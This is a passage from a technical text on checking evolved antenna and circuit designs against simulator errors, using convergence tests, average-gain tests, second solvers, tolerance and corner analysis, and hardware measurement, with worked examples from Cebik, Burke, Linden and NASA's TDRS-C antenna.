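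Every output used in the score has to settle as the model is divided into more segments. Cebik's *Notes on Modeling and Convergence Testing* describes a two-element beam whose gain stayed at 12.8 dBi between 46 and 138 segments while its feed resistance fell from 80 to 63 Ω. For another antenna, a square loop with thick horizontal sides and thin vertical ones, the impedance calculated by NEC2 never settled. Between 28 and 444 segments the gain hardly moved, but the resistance rose from 154 to 183 Ω and the reactance (the part of the impedance that stores energy instead of absorbing it) rose from 81 to 161 Ω. On a 50 Ω cable, this raised the VSWR from 4.0 to 6.6. The simpler program MININEC gave an impedance equivalent to a VSWR of 2.7. Cebik took MININEC's answer as the standard, and each refinement moved NEC2's answer further from it.

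Results can also converge to a wrong value. Burke (2019) explains in the *NEC-5 Validation Manual* that NEC2 does this where a wire's radius changes abruptly, because it places the current on the wire's axis. NEC4 corrected the problem by placing the current on the surface and checking the field on the axis.

Dividing a wire into ever shorter segments eventually breaks the thin-wire approximation. According to Burke, programs that treat the current as a filament start to have trouble when segments are shorter than about five wire radii. When the segments are much shorter than the radius, the computed current grows without limit. Corners cause failure at longer segment lengths. NEC4 failed on a thick square loop once the segments were about as long as the wire's radius, but on a straight wire of the same thickness it worked until they were about a sixth of the radius.

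A moderate number of segments may therefore be the most reliable. Cebik's *Convergence Revisited* reports that the reactance of a five-rod Yagi rose as he refined the NEC4 model to 23 segments per rod, each 4.5 radii long, then fell with further refinement. The changes were too small to matter for that antenna, but similar reversals appear in Cebik's *Notes on Fat-Wire Dipole Convergence*, which concludes that the convergence test becomes less applicable as wires get thicker. The segments in Linden's seven-wire antenna were about twelve radii long, so there is room to increase their number by 50% twice, which would shorten them to 8 and then 5.3 radii.

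### Averaging the gain over all directions

A lossless antenna must radiate all the power that it takes in. High gain in some directions has to come with low gain in others, so the gain averaged over every direction must equal 1 in free space. The average uses power ratios, not decibels. Over a perfect ground, all the power goes into the upper half of the sky, and by the usual convention the program averages over that half only, so the correct result is 2:

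average gain = k × radiated power / input power

where k is 1 in free space and 2 over perfect ground.

Suppose a simulated antenna in free space takes in 10 mW and radiates 12.6 mW. The average gain is 1.26, which is impossible for an antenna with no other source of power. The excess is 10 × log₁₀(1.26) = 1.0 dB, so a reported maximum gain of 11 dBi should be corrected to 10 dBi. Over perfect ground, the same error would produce an average gain of 2.52.

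The test takes one extra simulation, with the gain sampled every degree or two in all directions. Cebik's *The Average Gain Test Revisited* reports an average gain of 0.9957 for a simple dipole with samples either 2° or 0.5° apart, but antennas with narrow beams need finer sampling. In Cebik's *The Average Gain Test*, a free-space value between 0.95 and 1.05 passes, and one below 0.80 or above 1.20 means the model is questionable.

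One of Cebik's examples contains an error that a free-form search could easily find. He placed an unpowered rod beside a dipole about one and a half times as long and moved the two closer together. Both were one inch thick. The last column applies the correction to his figures.

| Spacing (rod diameters) | Reported gain (dBi) | Average gain | Corrected gain (dBi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.2 | 1.0003 | 2.2 |
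| 4 | 2.4 | 1.0628 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.2942 | 2.2 |

The antenna's real gain hardly changed, but at a spacing of two diameters NEC's figure was 1.1 dB too high. The three-diameter minimum discussed earlier would have excluded that model and kept the other two.

The same ratio can correct the feed resistance. In most models that fail the test, the resistance is too low when the gain is too high. At two diameters NEC gave 61 Ω, and multiplying by 1.2942 gives 79 Ω, close to the 75 Ω at the widest spacing. Cebik trusts this correction only when the average gain is near its ideal value and the reactance is low. The correction also assumes that the currents are right relative to one another. In the earlier example of false gain, an error in the feed current alone raised the resistance from 50 to 500 Ω and the gain by 10 dB. An average gain of 10 would reveal that error, but the correction would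 raise the resistance to 5,000 Ω, even further from the correct 50 Ω.

Some bad models pass the power balance test. Burke found that when the balance was off, the cause was an error in the input resistance, because the total radiated power is insensitive to errors in the currents. Those current errors can still make the reactance or the shape of the pattern wrong. A square loop of thick and thin wires, much like the one that never converged, had an average gain of 0.99. Cebik also describes a folded beam, with wires of very different thickness meeting at sharp angles, that had an average gain of 0.96 but did not converge at any number of segments he tried.

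Cebik calls each test necessary but not sufficient. A convergence test compares a model only with finer versions of itself, so it cannot reveal an error that all the versions share. The average gain test compares radiated power with input power, and misses any error that leaves their ratio unchanged. A model can pass either test and fail the other, and Cebik warns that a few may pass both and still be wrong. He knew of no systematic attempt to identify what makes a model likely to fail either test, and thought the final check was knowing from experience when a value is implausible.

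The test also requires the engineer to remove all electrical losses from the model, which hides supergain. An antenna that depends on perfectly conducting wire can have a correct average gain of 1 and still be impossible to build. For Pitzer's antenna, which had a simulated gain of 53 dB, an average near 1 would have suggested supergain. If its real gain was about 10 dB and the input power was wrong, the average would have been around 20,000. Simulating the antenna again with the metal's actual conductivity would show how much of any supergain remains. Conductivity can matter even for ordinary antennas if the wire is thin enough, as in an aluminium-wire example in *NEC-4 Manual Sample Files*.

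An engineer could build the average gain test into the fitness function and penalize every candidate that fails. Errors in the input power would then no longer raise a candidate's fitness. But passing the test would be weaker evidence that the winner's simulated gain is real, because the search would have selected for passing. Any false gain that remained would be of a kind the test misses.

### Checking a circuit

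For circuits, the first step is to list every current and the power dissipated in every component, then compare them with the limits on the data sheets. SPICE can provide these values from a single operating-point calculation. This check would have exposed the 210 mA flowing into the control terminal of a small transistor in Forsten's inverter, and the 5 W in one transistor of Lohn and colleagues' amplifier. A power balance would not reveal these overloads, because the power supplied equals the power dissipated whenever the currents balance at every node, even if the real component would burn out.

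Next, the engineer can simulate the circuit in the time domain, raising the supply from zero and applying a signal of realistic size. This shows whether the circuit starts, how large an output it can produce, and whether it oscillates. The engineer also has to run a convergence test on the time step, as on the segment length for an antenna.

A lossless inductor and capacitor connected together should oscillate forever at constant amplitude. Backward Euler, one of the simplest rules for stepping a circuit forward in time, multiplies the amplitude at each step by

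1 / √(1 + (2πh/T)²)

where h is the time step and T is the period of the oscillation. With 100 steps per cycle, the simulated oscillation loses 18% of its amplitude every cycle. With 200 steps, it loses 9%. This false damping can make an unstable amplifier look stable, and a search that rewards a steady output could select for it. The trapezoidal rule, the usual default in SPICE programs, avoids this damping but can add a false ringing of its own. An engineer should therefore repeat the simulation with a smaller maximum step and with a different rule.

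The next check is to change the device model. The replacement might be a more detailed model from the manufacturer, like the one Stoica and colleagues used to check their evolved logic gate, or one that includes effects missing from the first. Forsten's doubtful voltage reference is an obvious candidate for the second kind, because it ran a transistor backwards and the model didn't include breakdown. Varying the component values is a separate test, since a circuit can be simulated accurately and still be too sensitive to those values.

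A second circuit simulator may be a weaker check than it seems. Many simulators descend from SPICE and share its transistor equations, so running the same netlist and model file in two of them tests how they solve the equations but not whether the equations are accurate. That would still have been useful for Forsten's reference, where it was unclear which operating point to believe. The comparison is more informative when the simulators represent the circuit differently, as SPICE and Žaloudek and Sekanina's six-level simulator did.

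The check that takes the most work before manufacture comes last, because someone must first draw a layout showing where each component and wire will go. An extraction program calculates the resistance and capacitance of the wiring from the layout and adds them to the netlist, and the engineer simulates the circuit again. For the NASA amplifier, extraction would add the few picofarads of stray capacitance that could noticeably reduce its bandwidth.

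### What makes a second solver independent

Checking for an error in the assumptions behind an antenna simulator's equations requires a second solver that does not share the suspect assumption. NEC4 and NEC-5 look like a good pair because NEC-5 is almost a complete rewrite and the two programs find the currents differently. NEC4 requires the fields to cancel at one point on each segment, while NEC-5 applies the condition to the field along paths between the centres of neighbouring segments. Burke describes their numerical methods as mostly independent and thinks a result they agree on is probably accurate.

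For wires, though, both programs assume that the current is equally strong all the way round. Burke tested this on two long parallel wires, which act as a transmission line. The line's characteristic impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a wave travelling along it, has an exact formula:

Z₀ ≈ 120 Ω × cosh⁻¹(s/d)

Here s is the distance between the wires' axes and d is their diameter. When s/d is 1.1 and the wires almost touch, the formula gives 53 Ω. If the current stayed evenly spread around each wire, the impedance would be 120 Ω × ln(2s/d), or about 95 Ω. In Burke's tests, NEC4 and two versions of NEC-5's wire model agreed closely with one another, but all three departed from the exact curve once s/d fell below about 2.

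NEC-5 did follow the curve down to 1.1 when Burke modelled each wire as a tube with eight flat patches around its circumference, which let the current crowd towards the gap between the wires. An engineer who suspects that nearly touching wires have produced a false gain would therefore learn more from changing the type of model within NEC-5 than from comparing NEC-5's ordinary wires with NEC4's. The error matters much less at a spacing of three diameters, where the two formulas differ by only 2%.

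When two solvers disagree, the engineer needs a reason to trust one of them. For Cebik's lopsided triangle antenna, NEC2 converged to a gain of 2.19 dBi and MININEC to 3.39 dBi. Cebik rejected the higher figure because MININEC overstates the gain of antennas close to the ground, and this one was barely above the usual minimum height. In another comparison, the programs' gains differed by more than half a decibel, but the average gain test gave about 1.06 for NEC and 0.94 for MININEC. After Cebik used these values to correct the gains, the results agreed to within 1%.

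Agreement between solvers is also weak evidence about the built antenna if both simulate the same idealization. Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf, in *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, call it "improper and dangerous" to use such comparisons for validation, which means checking whether a simulation matches reality. They accept that comparing codes may help with verification, which means checking whether a program solves its equations correctly, but they would put better verification tests first. Burke's more favourable view concerns verification. He treats the simplifications in a model as a separate source of error, and notes that this error is often larger than the numerical error when simulations are compared with measurements.

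### The TDRS-C antenna

NASA's work on an antenna for TDRS-C, a communications satellite then planned for the early 2010s, used a second solver after the search and before fabrication. In *Evolutionary Design of a Phased Array Antenna Element*, Globus, Linden and Lohn wanted to design one element of an array of 46. Each element needed a gain above 15 dBic straight ahead and above 10 dBic out to 20° on either side, in both left-hand and right-hand circular polarization. Beyond 30°, the gain had to stay below 5 dBic. The original specification called for two kinds of element, one for receiving only at 2200–2300 MHz and one for transmitting and receiving at 2030–2113.5 MHz. Globus and colleagues looked for a single design that could do both.

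The search covered only Yagi antennas made of crossed rods. One number set the height, between three and four wavelengths, and each further pair of numbers set the spacing and size of one cross. After the first, each cross had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the size of the one before. This encoding excludes most of the geometry that causes trouble in NEC, such as wires tangled at arbitrary angles.

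Globus and colleagues simulated every candidate in NEC4 over an infinite ground plane, which was faster and which they judged accurate enough. The fitness function used VSWR and gain at six frequencies from 2030 to 2300 MHz. It heavily penalized a VSWR above 3 and rewarded gain up to 0.25 dB above each of the two minimum gains, a safety margin for simulation errors. It had no term for radiation to the sides, but concentrating the power straight ahead reduced it.

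The search had three stages:

| Stage | Starting point | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | About 150 runs with varied settings | Up to 50,000 per run |
| First hill climb | The best antenna from each run | Up to 100,000 per antenna |
| Second hill climb | The 23 best antennas from the first climb | Up to 100,000 per antenna |

A hill climb makes random changes to one design and keeps those that improve its score. The three stages together allowed about 25 million NEC4 simulations. Most of the 23 finalists nearly met the specification, and one exceeded it.

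The safety margin was small for a search of that size. The margin of 0.25 dB is about 6% in power, so a model with an average gain of 1.06 in free space, or 2.12 over perfect ground, would use up all of it. Cebik's scale rates such a model as quite usable for most purposes. The margin also had to hold at twelve points, covering six frequencies at each of two angles. If the simulator's errors had a standard deviation of 0.25 dB, a design that only just reached its target with the margin included would have a 16% chance of missing the actual requirement at any given point. The chance of missing it at one or more points would be higher, up to 87% if the errors were independent, though errors at neighbouring frequencies are usually correlated.

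An engineer running a convergence test would have had little room to shorten the segments. The rods had a radius of 1.59 mm, so by Burke's rule the segments should be at least 7.9 mm long. The upper limit, a tenth of a wavelength, is 13 mm at 2300 MHz. Starting from the longest segments, the engineer could increase their number by 50% only once before they became too short. Globus and colleagues report neither a convergence test nor an average gain.

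Only one finalist exceeded the specification, and they analysed it in WIPL-D 5.2, which they describe as more accurate and complex than the simulation used in the search. WIPL-D's *Antenna Placement on Electrically Large Platforms* (2018) explains that WIPL-D also uses the method of moments, but represents the current with higher-order polynomials. It could therefore expose errors in how NEC4 approximated the current along each rod. If both models contained the same simplification, such as an infinite ground plane, the comparison would not have revealed the resulting error.

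Another evolutionary algorithm, developed at the company JEM Engineering, then made small adjustments to the design. If WIPL-D scored these candidates, as the order of the work suggests, it was no longer an independent check, because the algorithm would have favoured adjustments that WIPL-D overestimated as well as real improvements. Minor tuning leaves much less scope for this than a search of millions of designs. Returning to NEC4 could have helped detect errors peculiar to WIPL-D, but the original search had already used 25 million NEC4 evaluations and could have favoured designs that benefited from NEC4's own errors. A third solver, or a WIPL-D analysis of all 23 finalists before any retuning, would have been more informative.

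The finished antenna was 47 cm high and had 15 crosses. Globus and colleagues had it built and measured in a test chamber. This was the first check whose results had not been used to select the design. They describe the measurements as largely consistent with the simulation, and Linden, Hornby and colleagues write that the two correspond well. The measurements are good evidence for this antenna, but they can't be used to estimate how often designs that scored well in NEC4 would have failed, because only one of the 23 was tested with the second solver and in the chamber.

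## Testing whether a design survives small variations

A second solver can confirm an antenna's gain for the exact wire lengths in the input file, but no built antenna will have exactly those lengths. A workshop bends each wire slightly wrong, a capacitor sold as 100 nF may be 95 or 105 nF, and a circuit has to work in a cold room as well as a warm one. Tolerance analysis simulates a design repeatedly with small changes like these. Its main purpose is to estimate how many built copies will work, but it also exposes some simulator exploits, because a false score often depends on an exact dimension or value.

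### Sampling the copies that might be built

The engineer first chooses which quantities to vary. For an antenna, these are mainly the dimensions, and for a circuit, they are the component values, the mismatch between transistors, the temperature and the supply voltage. The engineer then gives each quantity a distribution. A normal distribution suits dimensions whose scatter the workshop has measured, and a uniform one is a common choice when a data sheet gives only limits, such as ±5%. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a program draws a random value for every quantity, simulates that copy of the design and checks it against the specification. After many draws, the share of copies that pass estimates the yield, which is the fraction of built copies that will work.

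A filter made from one inductor and one capacitor shows how much a small variation can matter. It resonates at the frequency

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

where L is the inductance and C the capacitance. Suppose the filter should pass a band 1% wide around 1 MHz, from 995 to 1,005 kHz. If L and C are both 5% high, the resonance falls to 1/1.05 of its intended frequency, or 952 kHz, a shift of 4.8%. The band that the filter passes now lies entirely below the wanted one, and a signal at 1 MHz emerges at about a tenth of its intended voltage. In a filter with a 20% bandwidth, the same shift costs only about 10% of the voltage.

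The result also depends on whether the variations are linked. If L is 5% high and C is 5% low, the errors nearly cancel, and the resonance moves by about 0.1%. If the two vary independently and uniformly within ±5%, the resonance stays inside the 1% band in about 19% of copies. An engineer who assumes independence when parts from one batch all deviate in the same direction will miscalculate the yield.

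The number of samples determines how strong a claim the engineer can make. If a design's true pass rate were 95%, the chance that 59 random copies would all pass is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, and a lower pass rate would make it even smaller. So if all 59 pass, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the pass rate is at least 95%. If one copy fails, the same claim requires 93 samples. With no failures, claiming a pass rate of at least 99% at the same confidence requires 299 samples, and claiming at least 99.9% requires 2,995. Memory chips repeat the same cell so many times that even rare failures matter. *Breaking the Tuning Barrier* (2026) uses 10,000 samples at each of five operating conditions as its reference for memory circuits.

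This arithmetic holds only if the engineer chose the design before drawing the samples. A design with a true pass rate of 90% has only a 0.2% chance of passing 59 samples in a row, but a search that tried 10,000 such designs would find about 20 that passed. If a search used tolerance samples to score designs, its winner therefore needs to be tested on new samples drawn after the search ends.

### Corner analysis for chips

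On a chip, much of the variation affects every transistor at once. According to McConaghy and Gielen, chips and manufacturing runs differ by 10–20%, whereas neighbouring devices on one chip differ by only 1–2%. Human designers therefore make performance depend on ratios. Two equal resistors that are both 20% high still divide a 2 V signal to exactly 1 V, and a 1% mismatch between them changes the output by only about 5 mV. Free-form evolution selects for ratios only if the fitness function includes variation, because designs that depend on absolute values work just as well in a nominal simulation.

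Corner analysis tests the extremes of the shared variation instead of sampling it. The process corners usually have the n-type and p-type transistors both typical, both slow, both fast, or one slow and the other fast, in either order. The engineer simulates the circuit at each process corner with several supply voltages and temperatures, and takes the worst result. The numbers of options multiply, so an example in the documentation of PyOPUS, a Python library for circuit design, has 90 corners from three supply voltages, three temperatures, five models for one kind of transistor and two for another.

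Corner tests are quick, but they can miss the worst case. McConaghy and Gielen consider fast and slow corners suitable only for digital circuits, because they bracket transistor speed rather than the quantities that matter in an analog design. A voltage reference, for instance, may have the same output at both ends of its temperature range and a different one in the middle. Corners also leave out mismatch, so engineers often run Monte Carlo samples at each corner.

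A search can leave failures at corners it doesn't test. *AnalogScout* (Long and Zhu, 2026) compared several automated methods for choosing transistor sizes in amplifiers, including an evolution strategy. The methods checked every performance specification at nine corners, but they checked only at the typical corner that each transistor stayed at least 50 mV inside its normal operating region. When independent scripts measured 156 designs again at all nine corners, 46 failed. Forty of those missed only the 50 mV margin, and the other six missed a specification by at most 0.5%. The simulator was not at fault; nearly all the failures occurred at the eight corners where the methods had not checked the margin.

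Long and Zhu also ran 500 mismatch samples on their best designs, with a target yield of 95%. One amplifier had passed at the corners but reached a yield of only 91.4%. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Variation inside the search

*PPAAS* (2025) describes how designers usually leave some margin at nominal conditions and then adjust the design across the corners. An evolutionary search can follow the same order by testing only its finalists for tolerance to variations. This saves computation, but every finalist may be fragile because the search did not favour sturdy designs. The search can instead simulate several varied copies of every candidate and include the results in the fitness function, as the search for NASA's Space Technology 5 antenna did with random manufacturing errors.

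The cost depends on how thorough the test is. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *GLOVA*, used a set of 30 corners for circuits in a 28 nm process, and a stricter test with 100 mismatch samples at each corner:

| Test | Simulations per design | Ten finalists | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal conditions only | 1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 30 corners | 30 | 300 | 300,000 |
| 59 random samples | 59 | 590 | 590,000 |
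| 30 corners with 100 samples each | 3,000 | 30,000 | 30 million |

For larger searches, these tests can take too long to be practical. In 2005, McConaghy and Gielen estimated the time needed to test 100 million designs at eight corners, with ten random samples at each corner and one minute per simulation. The run would take 15 years on 1,000 computers. Including each layout's stray resistances and capacitances would make it about ten times as long, or 152 years. Computers have become much faster since, but they expected each new generation of chips to need more elaborate simulation. They credit John Koza's group with adding corners to the tests of its evolved circuits in 2004.

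A program can avoid many of these simulations by rejecting most candidates after only a few. Kim, Park and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program that simulated each candidate with three mismatch samples at the corner that had recently given the worst results. It started the full test only if the mean result plus four standard deviations was within the limit. For one latch circuit, the whole process took 3,103 simulations, barely more than the 3,000 in the full test. A sense amplifier for memory chips took 6,916.

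Kong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PVTSizing 2.0*, also simulate only some of the corners in most rounds. Their program keeps a record for each corner. They warn that these records may come from different designs, so every corner can show a pass even though no single design passes them all. The program therefore reports success only after one design has passed at every corner.

The fitness function also has to combine the results into one score, usually the mean or the worst score. Suppose one circuit scores 100 in four varied copies and 0 in the fifth, while another scores 75 in all five. The first has the higher mean, 80, but the second has the better worst score. The worst score is more suitable for a product that has to work every time.

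The worst-case score also protects against exploitation better than the mean does. If the fault in the earlier example, which adds 10 to a design's score, depends on an exact dimension and so appears in only one of ten varied copies, the mean rises by only 1. In a search of 10,000 designs, the best faulty one would then average about 2.7, below the 4.3 of the best sound one. If the fault added 100, the mean would rise by 10, and the faulty design would again have the highest mean. The worst-case score would not rise in either case. False scores of that size are possible, as the negative VSWR calculated for the F-5 tail antenna showed.

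With few samples, though, scoring a design by its worst result is a weak test. A design that fails in 5% of copies has a 77% chance of passing five random ones. If the program keeps that score, the design can remain a parent for many generations. Drawing new samples whenever a parent competes again prevents this but requires more simulations.

### Circuits evolved to tolerate faults

In *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits* (2009), Kim, Wong and Lipson put much larger variations into the fitness function. They evolved low-pass filters from resistors, capacitors and inductors, with a population of 20 over 10,000 generations. They imitated a partial short circuit by placing a resistor across a component, and a partial disconnection by placing one in series with it. Each candidate's score at a given level of damage was its performance with the fault in the worst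 possible place. They ran each version of the search five times and compared the results with those of ordinary evolution, which scored only undamaged circuits.

The method clearly made circuits more robust to partial short circuits. Kim, Wong and Lipson measured robustness by adding up the worst-case scores at 101 levels of damage. Ordinary evolution averaged 1.63, and the best version of the robust search, which tested each candidate undamaged and at the maximum damage, averaged 3.11. With a 500 Ω resistor across a component, the best robust filter degraded by 6.27% on their measure, while the ordinary one no longer worked as a filter. Both kinds of circuit had about nine or ten components, so the robustness did not come from extra components.

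The results for partial disconnection were less convincing. The best version averaged 1.23, against 1.14 for ordinary evolution, but this difference was smaller than the variation between its runs. A search that tested a single level of damage averaged only 0.71, worse than ordinary evolution. The best individual circuit kept its function, losing 3.52% with 2 kΩ in series, but its response was imperfect even without damage. Robustness can therefore somewhat reduce nominal performance, and a search that tests the wrong variations may not produce robustness at all.

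Ordinary evolution took 200,000 simulations per run. The robust searches took between about 416,000 and 646,000, and would have needed 2 to 3.5 million without a shortcut. The program stopped simulating faults for a candidate once its worst-case score fell below the score of the worst parent, because more faults could not raise the score and the candidate could not survive. This doesn't work with a mean score, because later results could raise it.

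Kim, Wong and Lipson then built two of the robust filters and two "tamper-evident" ones, which they had evolved to fail after any modification. They replaced each evolved component value with the nearest standard one, which also tested the designs' tolerance to changes of up to about 10%. The robust filters still performed much as SPICE had predicted. In the tamper-evident filters, the rounding changed both the performance and which component was least sensitive to damage.

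### Noise that a search cannot rely on

Tolerance analysis varies quantities that will vary in reality. To prevent exploitation, an engineer can also vary details that exist only in the simulator. Jakobi (1997) developed this idea for robots in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*. He divided a simulation into interactions modelled on reality and details that the program needs but that have no real counterpart. He argued that the program should vary the modelled interactions slightly, so that controllers evolve to cope with inaccuracies in the model. It should vary the artificial details so widely that only controllers that ignore them score well consistently.

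The simulator's settings have to vary from one trial to the next. If every trial has the same high level of noise, the noise becomes something a design can rely on, as the light seeker evolved with doubled noise did. Jakobi's method gives each controller several trials under different settings, including different noise levels, and averages the scores.

Jakobi tested his method on a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. His simulator was deliberately crude, with about 300 lines of code, two small tables and no model of the junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it into the middle of a second one. That left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. To stop evolved controllers from exploiting this false wall, Jakobi made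 the sensors facing it return high values in some trials, low values in others and random values in the rest. He also varied the width of the corridors, the robot's starting angle, its steering and the range of its sensors between trials.

Jakobi ran an evolved controller on the real robot 60 times, 20 times in each of three mazes. It turned the correct way every time, even in a corridor 11 cm wide, although all the simulated corridors were at least 13 cm wide. By the same arithmetic as for 59 samples, 60 successes support a success rate of at least 95% in mazes like these. Jakobi did not test a controller evolved without the variation, so it is unclear how much the variation contributed to the success. Roboticists have since developed a similar approach called domain randomization, which is the main subject of the review *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations*.

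Jakobi saw no reason why other branches of engineering could not adapt his techniques. In an antenna simulation, the number of segments is an artificial detail, since a real wire isn't divided into segments. A program could simulate each candidate with two or three different segment counts and keep the worst score, which would penalize any design whose gain depended on a particular count. Circuit simulators have similar details: the time step, the starting voltages, and helper resistors like those Koza's group used. Forsten did something close to this when he swept the supply voltage for his second voltage reference.

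The method has two limits. Too much variation can prevent any good design from evolving. The harder problem, according to Jakobi, is identifying the artificial details, because many are subtle by-products of how someone wrote the simulator.

### Errors that nearby designs share

Small variations remove a false score only if they reach beyond the range where the error occurs. The result for Forsten's first voltage reference went from good to bad when the starting voltage moved by less than a millivolt, so almost any variation would have revealed the problem. Supergain is also fragile, because it relies on strong currents whose effects nearly cancel. If supergain explains Pitzer's simulated gain of 53 dB, changing the rod lengths by a fraction of a millimetre would probably remove most of that gain.

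Other errors persist over a much wider range of dimensions. In Cebik's model of a dipole beside an unpowered rod, NEC's false gain changed only gradually with the spacing, so a search that varied the rod's position by a tenth of a diameter could still favour designs with this error. Increasing the variation until the error disappears would also reject good designs.

A design can also fail the test without exploiting the simulator. The filter with the 1% bandwidth is fragile, but SPICE simulates it correctly, and someone could build it by adjusting each copy by hand.

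Simulating variations of a design does not help when every simulated copy omits the same physical effect. An engineer could vary every component in the NASA amplifier's netlist by 10% and simulate thousands of copies without seeing how stray capacitance affects its bandwidth, because none of the copies contains the stray capacitor. Adding one to the netlist and varying it from 0 to 5 pF would reveal the problem, but only an engineer who already suspected stray capacitance would add one.

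The filters that Kim, Wong and Lipson built had an error of this kind. At low frequencies, all four should have produced 1 V, but they measured between 910 and 960 mV. The robust and fragile circuits both fell short, so sensitivity to variation probably doesn't explain the error. With the 2 V source and the two 1 kΩ resistors in these filters, an extra 83 to 198 Ω in the signal path would account for the whole difference. The inductors' wire could plausibly have that much resistance, although nobody reported measuring it.

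## Building the design and explaining its difference from simulation

A built design almost never performs exactly as simulated. The difference may come from a bad measurement, a fabrication error, something missing from the model, or the simulator itself, and the engineer has to rule out the other causes before attributing the difference to the simulator. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes how Linden's team ran the search's best designs through a second, more accurate simulator and built only those that still looked promising.

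### Measuring an antenna

Ordinary antennas have the same gain pattern when they transmit and when they receive, so an engineer can simulate an antenna as a transmitter and measure it as a receiver. Typically, a horn antenna transmits from a fixed position while the antenna under test turns on a mount and a receiver records the power at each angle. To find the absolute gain, the engineer swaps in a reference antenna of known gain and compares the received power. If the reference has a gain of 15 dB and the antenna under test picks up 2 dB more power, the antenna under test has a gain of 17 dB.

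Reflections from walls would add to the direct signal, so engineers often measure antennas in an anechoic chamber, a room lined with material that absorbs radio waves. Linden measured his crooked-wire antennas in one. He measured the Yagis on an outdoor range 2,600 feet (about 790 m) long, where weather and ground reflections can disturb the results.

The two antennas also have to be far enough apart. Close to any antenna there are fields that store energy without carrying it away, and they die out within a few wavelengths. Beyond them lies the far field, where most antennas do their work. A common rule for the minimum distance is

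R = 2D² / λ

where D is the antenna's largest dimension and λ is the wavelength. At this distance, the paths from the antenna's centre and edge differ by at most a sixteenth of a wavelength. Linden's seven-wire antenna was less than 9 cm high, but it stood on a metal plate 1.2 m square, which radiates too. Counting the plate's width as D, the rule gives about 15 m at 1600 MHz.

Reflection at the feed is easier to measure. A network analyser sends a known signal down the cable and records how much comes back, and the surroundings hardly matter as long as no metal is close enough to interact with the antenna. The result also affects the gain, because reflected power never reaches the antenna:

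loss in dB = −10 log₁₀(1 − [(VSWR − 1) / (VSWR + 1)]²)

At a VSWR of 3, the loss from impedance mismatch is 1.25 dB. The gain that NEC calculates excludes this loss, but the "realized gain" given in many measurement reports includes it. An engineer who compares the two without a correction will mistake the 1.25 dB difference for a reality gap.

### Testing a circuit

A cautious engineer testing a circuit limits the supply current, raises the voltage from zero and compares the steady voltages with SPICE's operating point. The engineer then applies signals and realistic loads. Stoica and colleagues, for example, applied every possible sequence of inputs to their manufactured NAND/NOR gate.

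Connecting a measuring instrument can change how the circuit behaves. A typical oscilloscope probe has a resistance of about 10 MΩ to ground. If a node gets its voltage only through a 1 GΩ resistance, connecting the probe lowers that voltage to about 1% of its original value. In their work on programmable chips, Stoica and colleagues list this loading among the possible faults of hardware tests. They also list delays between signals, artefacts from signal generators and sampling, and charge left behind by the previous circuit on the same chip.

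### An order for the diagnosis

It makes sense to check the test equipment first, since a bad measurement invalidates every later comparison. The solver comes last because solver errors are the hardest to demonstrate, and the other causes can produce the same discrepancy.

| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Test equipment | Measure a simple antenna or circuit of known behaviour in the same set-up |
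| Fabrication error | Measure the built copy's dimensions or component values, and simulate those |
| Idealized surroundings | Add the missing plate, support, cable or wiring to the model, or change it on the bench and see whether the discrepancy changes |
| Solver error | Refine the corrected model, then try an independent solver |

Fabrication errors often shift an antenna's behaviour to another frequency without changing it much. Linden also built a six-wire version of the crooked-wire antenna, and its centre frequency was 1550 MHz instead of 1600 MHz because the copy did not match the design exactly. Making every wire 3.2% too long, an error of less than 3 mm over the antenna's 8.66 cm height, would produce that shift. The measured patterns otherwise matched the simulation well. An engineer who measured only at 1600 MHz and did not consider the shift might have blamed NEC2 for the mismatch.

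Sometimes one simple measurement can confirm or rule out a suspected cause of the difference from simulation. For example, measuring the inductors' resistance with an ohmmeter would have shown whether their wire caused the low output of the filters that Kim, Wong and Lipson built.

If the engineer finds a solver error, they can test for exploitation by correcting the simulator and rescoring some of the losing designs. If the winner still beats them, the error probably did not determine which design won.

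### Linden's monopole and Yagis

The loaded monopole was the simplest antenna Linden built. It was a vertical wire with a folded wire attached, described by six lengths. He wanted it to radiate evenly over the whole sky but did not require circular polarization. The search found a lopsided shape, which surprised him because a symmetrical antenna seemed more likely to give an even pattern.

Linden reports in his summary that gain varied by only 0.4 dB on average and that measurement confirmed this. His measurements support a weaker claim. In simulation, the gain of the antenna he built varied by less than 1.25 dB between its best and worst directions. On the real antenna, it varied by less than 4 dB over nearly the whole sky. These are full ranges, so neither can be compared directly with an average of 0.4 dB. He attributed the ripples in gain, and the loss of signal near the horizon, to the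 finite size of the plate under the antenna. He also built the antenna only to within about 1 mm, although one of its six lengths was 2.4 mm.

The test measured relative gain, which is enough to judge how even the gain was across directions but could not have revealed a false gain that was the same in every direction. It also left out the loss from impedance mismatch, which would have been large here. The computed impedance, 133 Ω of resistance and 229 Ω of reactance, gives a VSWR of about 11 on a 50 Ω cable, so more than two thirds of the power would be reflected.

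For the high-gain Yagis, Linden measured absolute gain and estimated the errors. The reference horn's gain was uncertain by 0.17 dB (one standard deviation). Reflections from the terrain made the reading fluctuate by about ±0.3 dB as he moved the antenna along a track. He put the total uncertainty at about 0.5 dB for absolute gain and 0.3 dB for the difference between two antennas. He also corrected for the mismatch at the feed.

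| Yagi | Highest simulated gain | Highest measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 17.1 dB | 16.2 dB |
| Evolved | 17.6 dB | 17.0 dB |
| Difference | 0.5 dB | 0.8 dB |

Both antennas had lower measured gain than simulated, which Linden attributed to the reference horn. The data are consistent with this explanation, because an error in the horn's gain would lower both readings equally without changing the difference between them. The evolved antenna's measured advantage of 0.8 dB is well above the 0.3 dB uncertainty and agrees with the simulated advantage of 0.5 dB to within that uncertainty. Linden rounds the improvement to about 1 dB in the summary.

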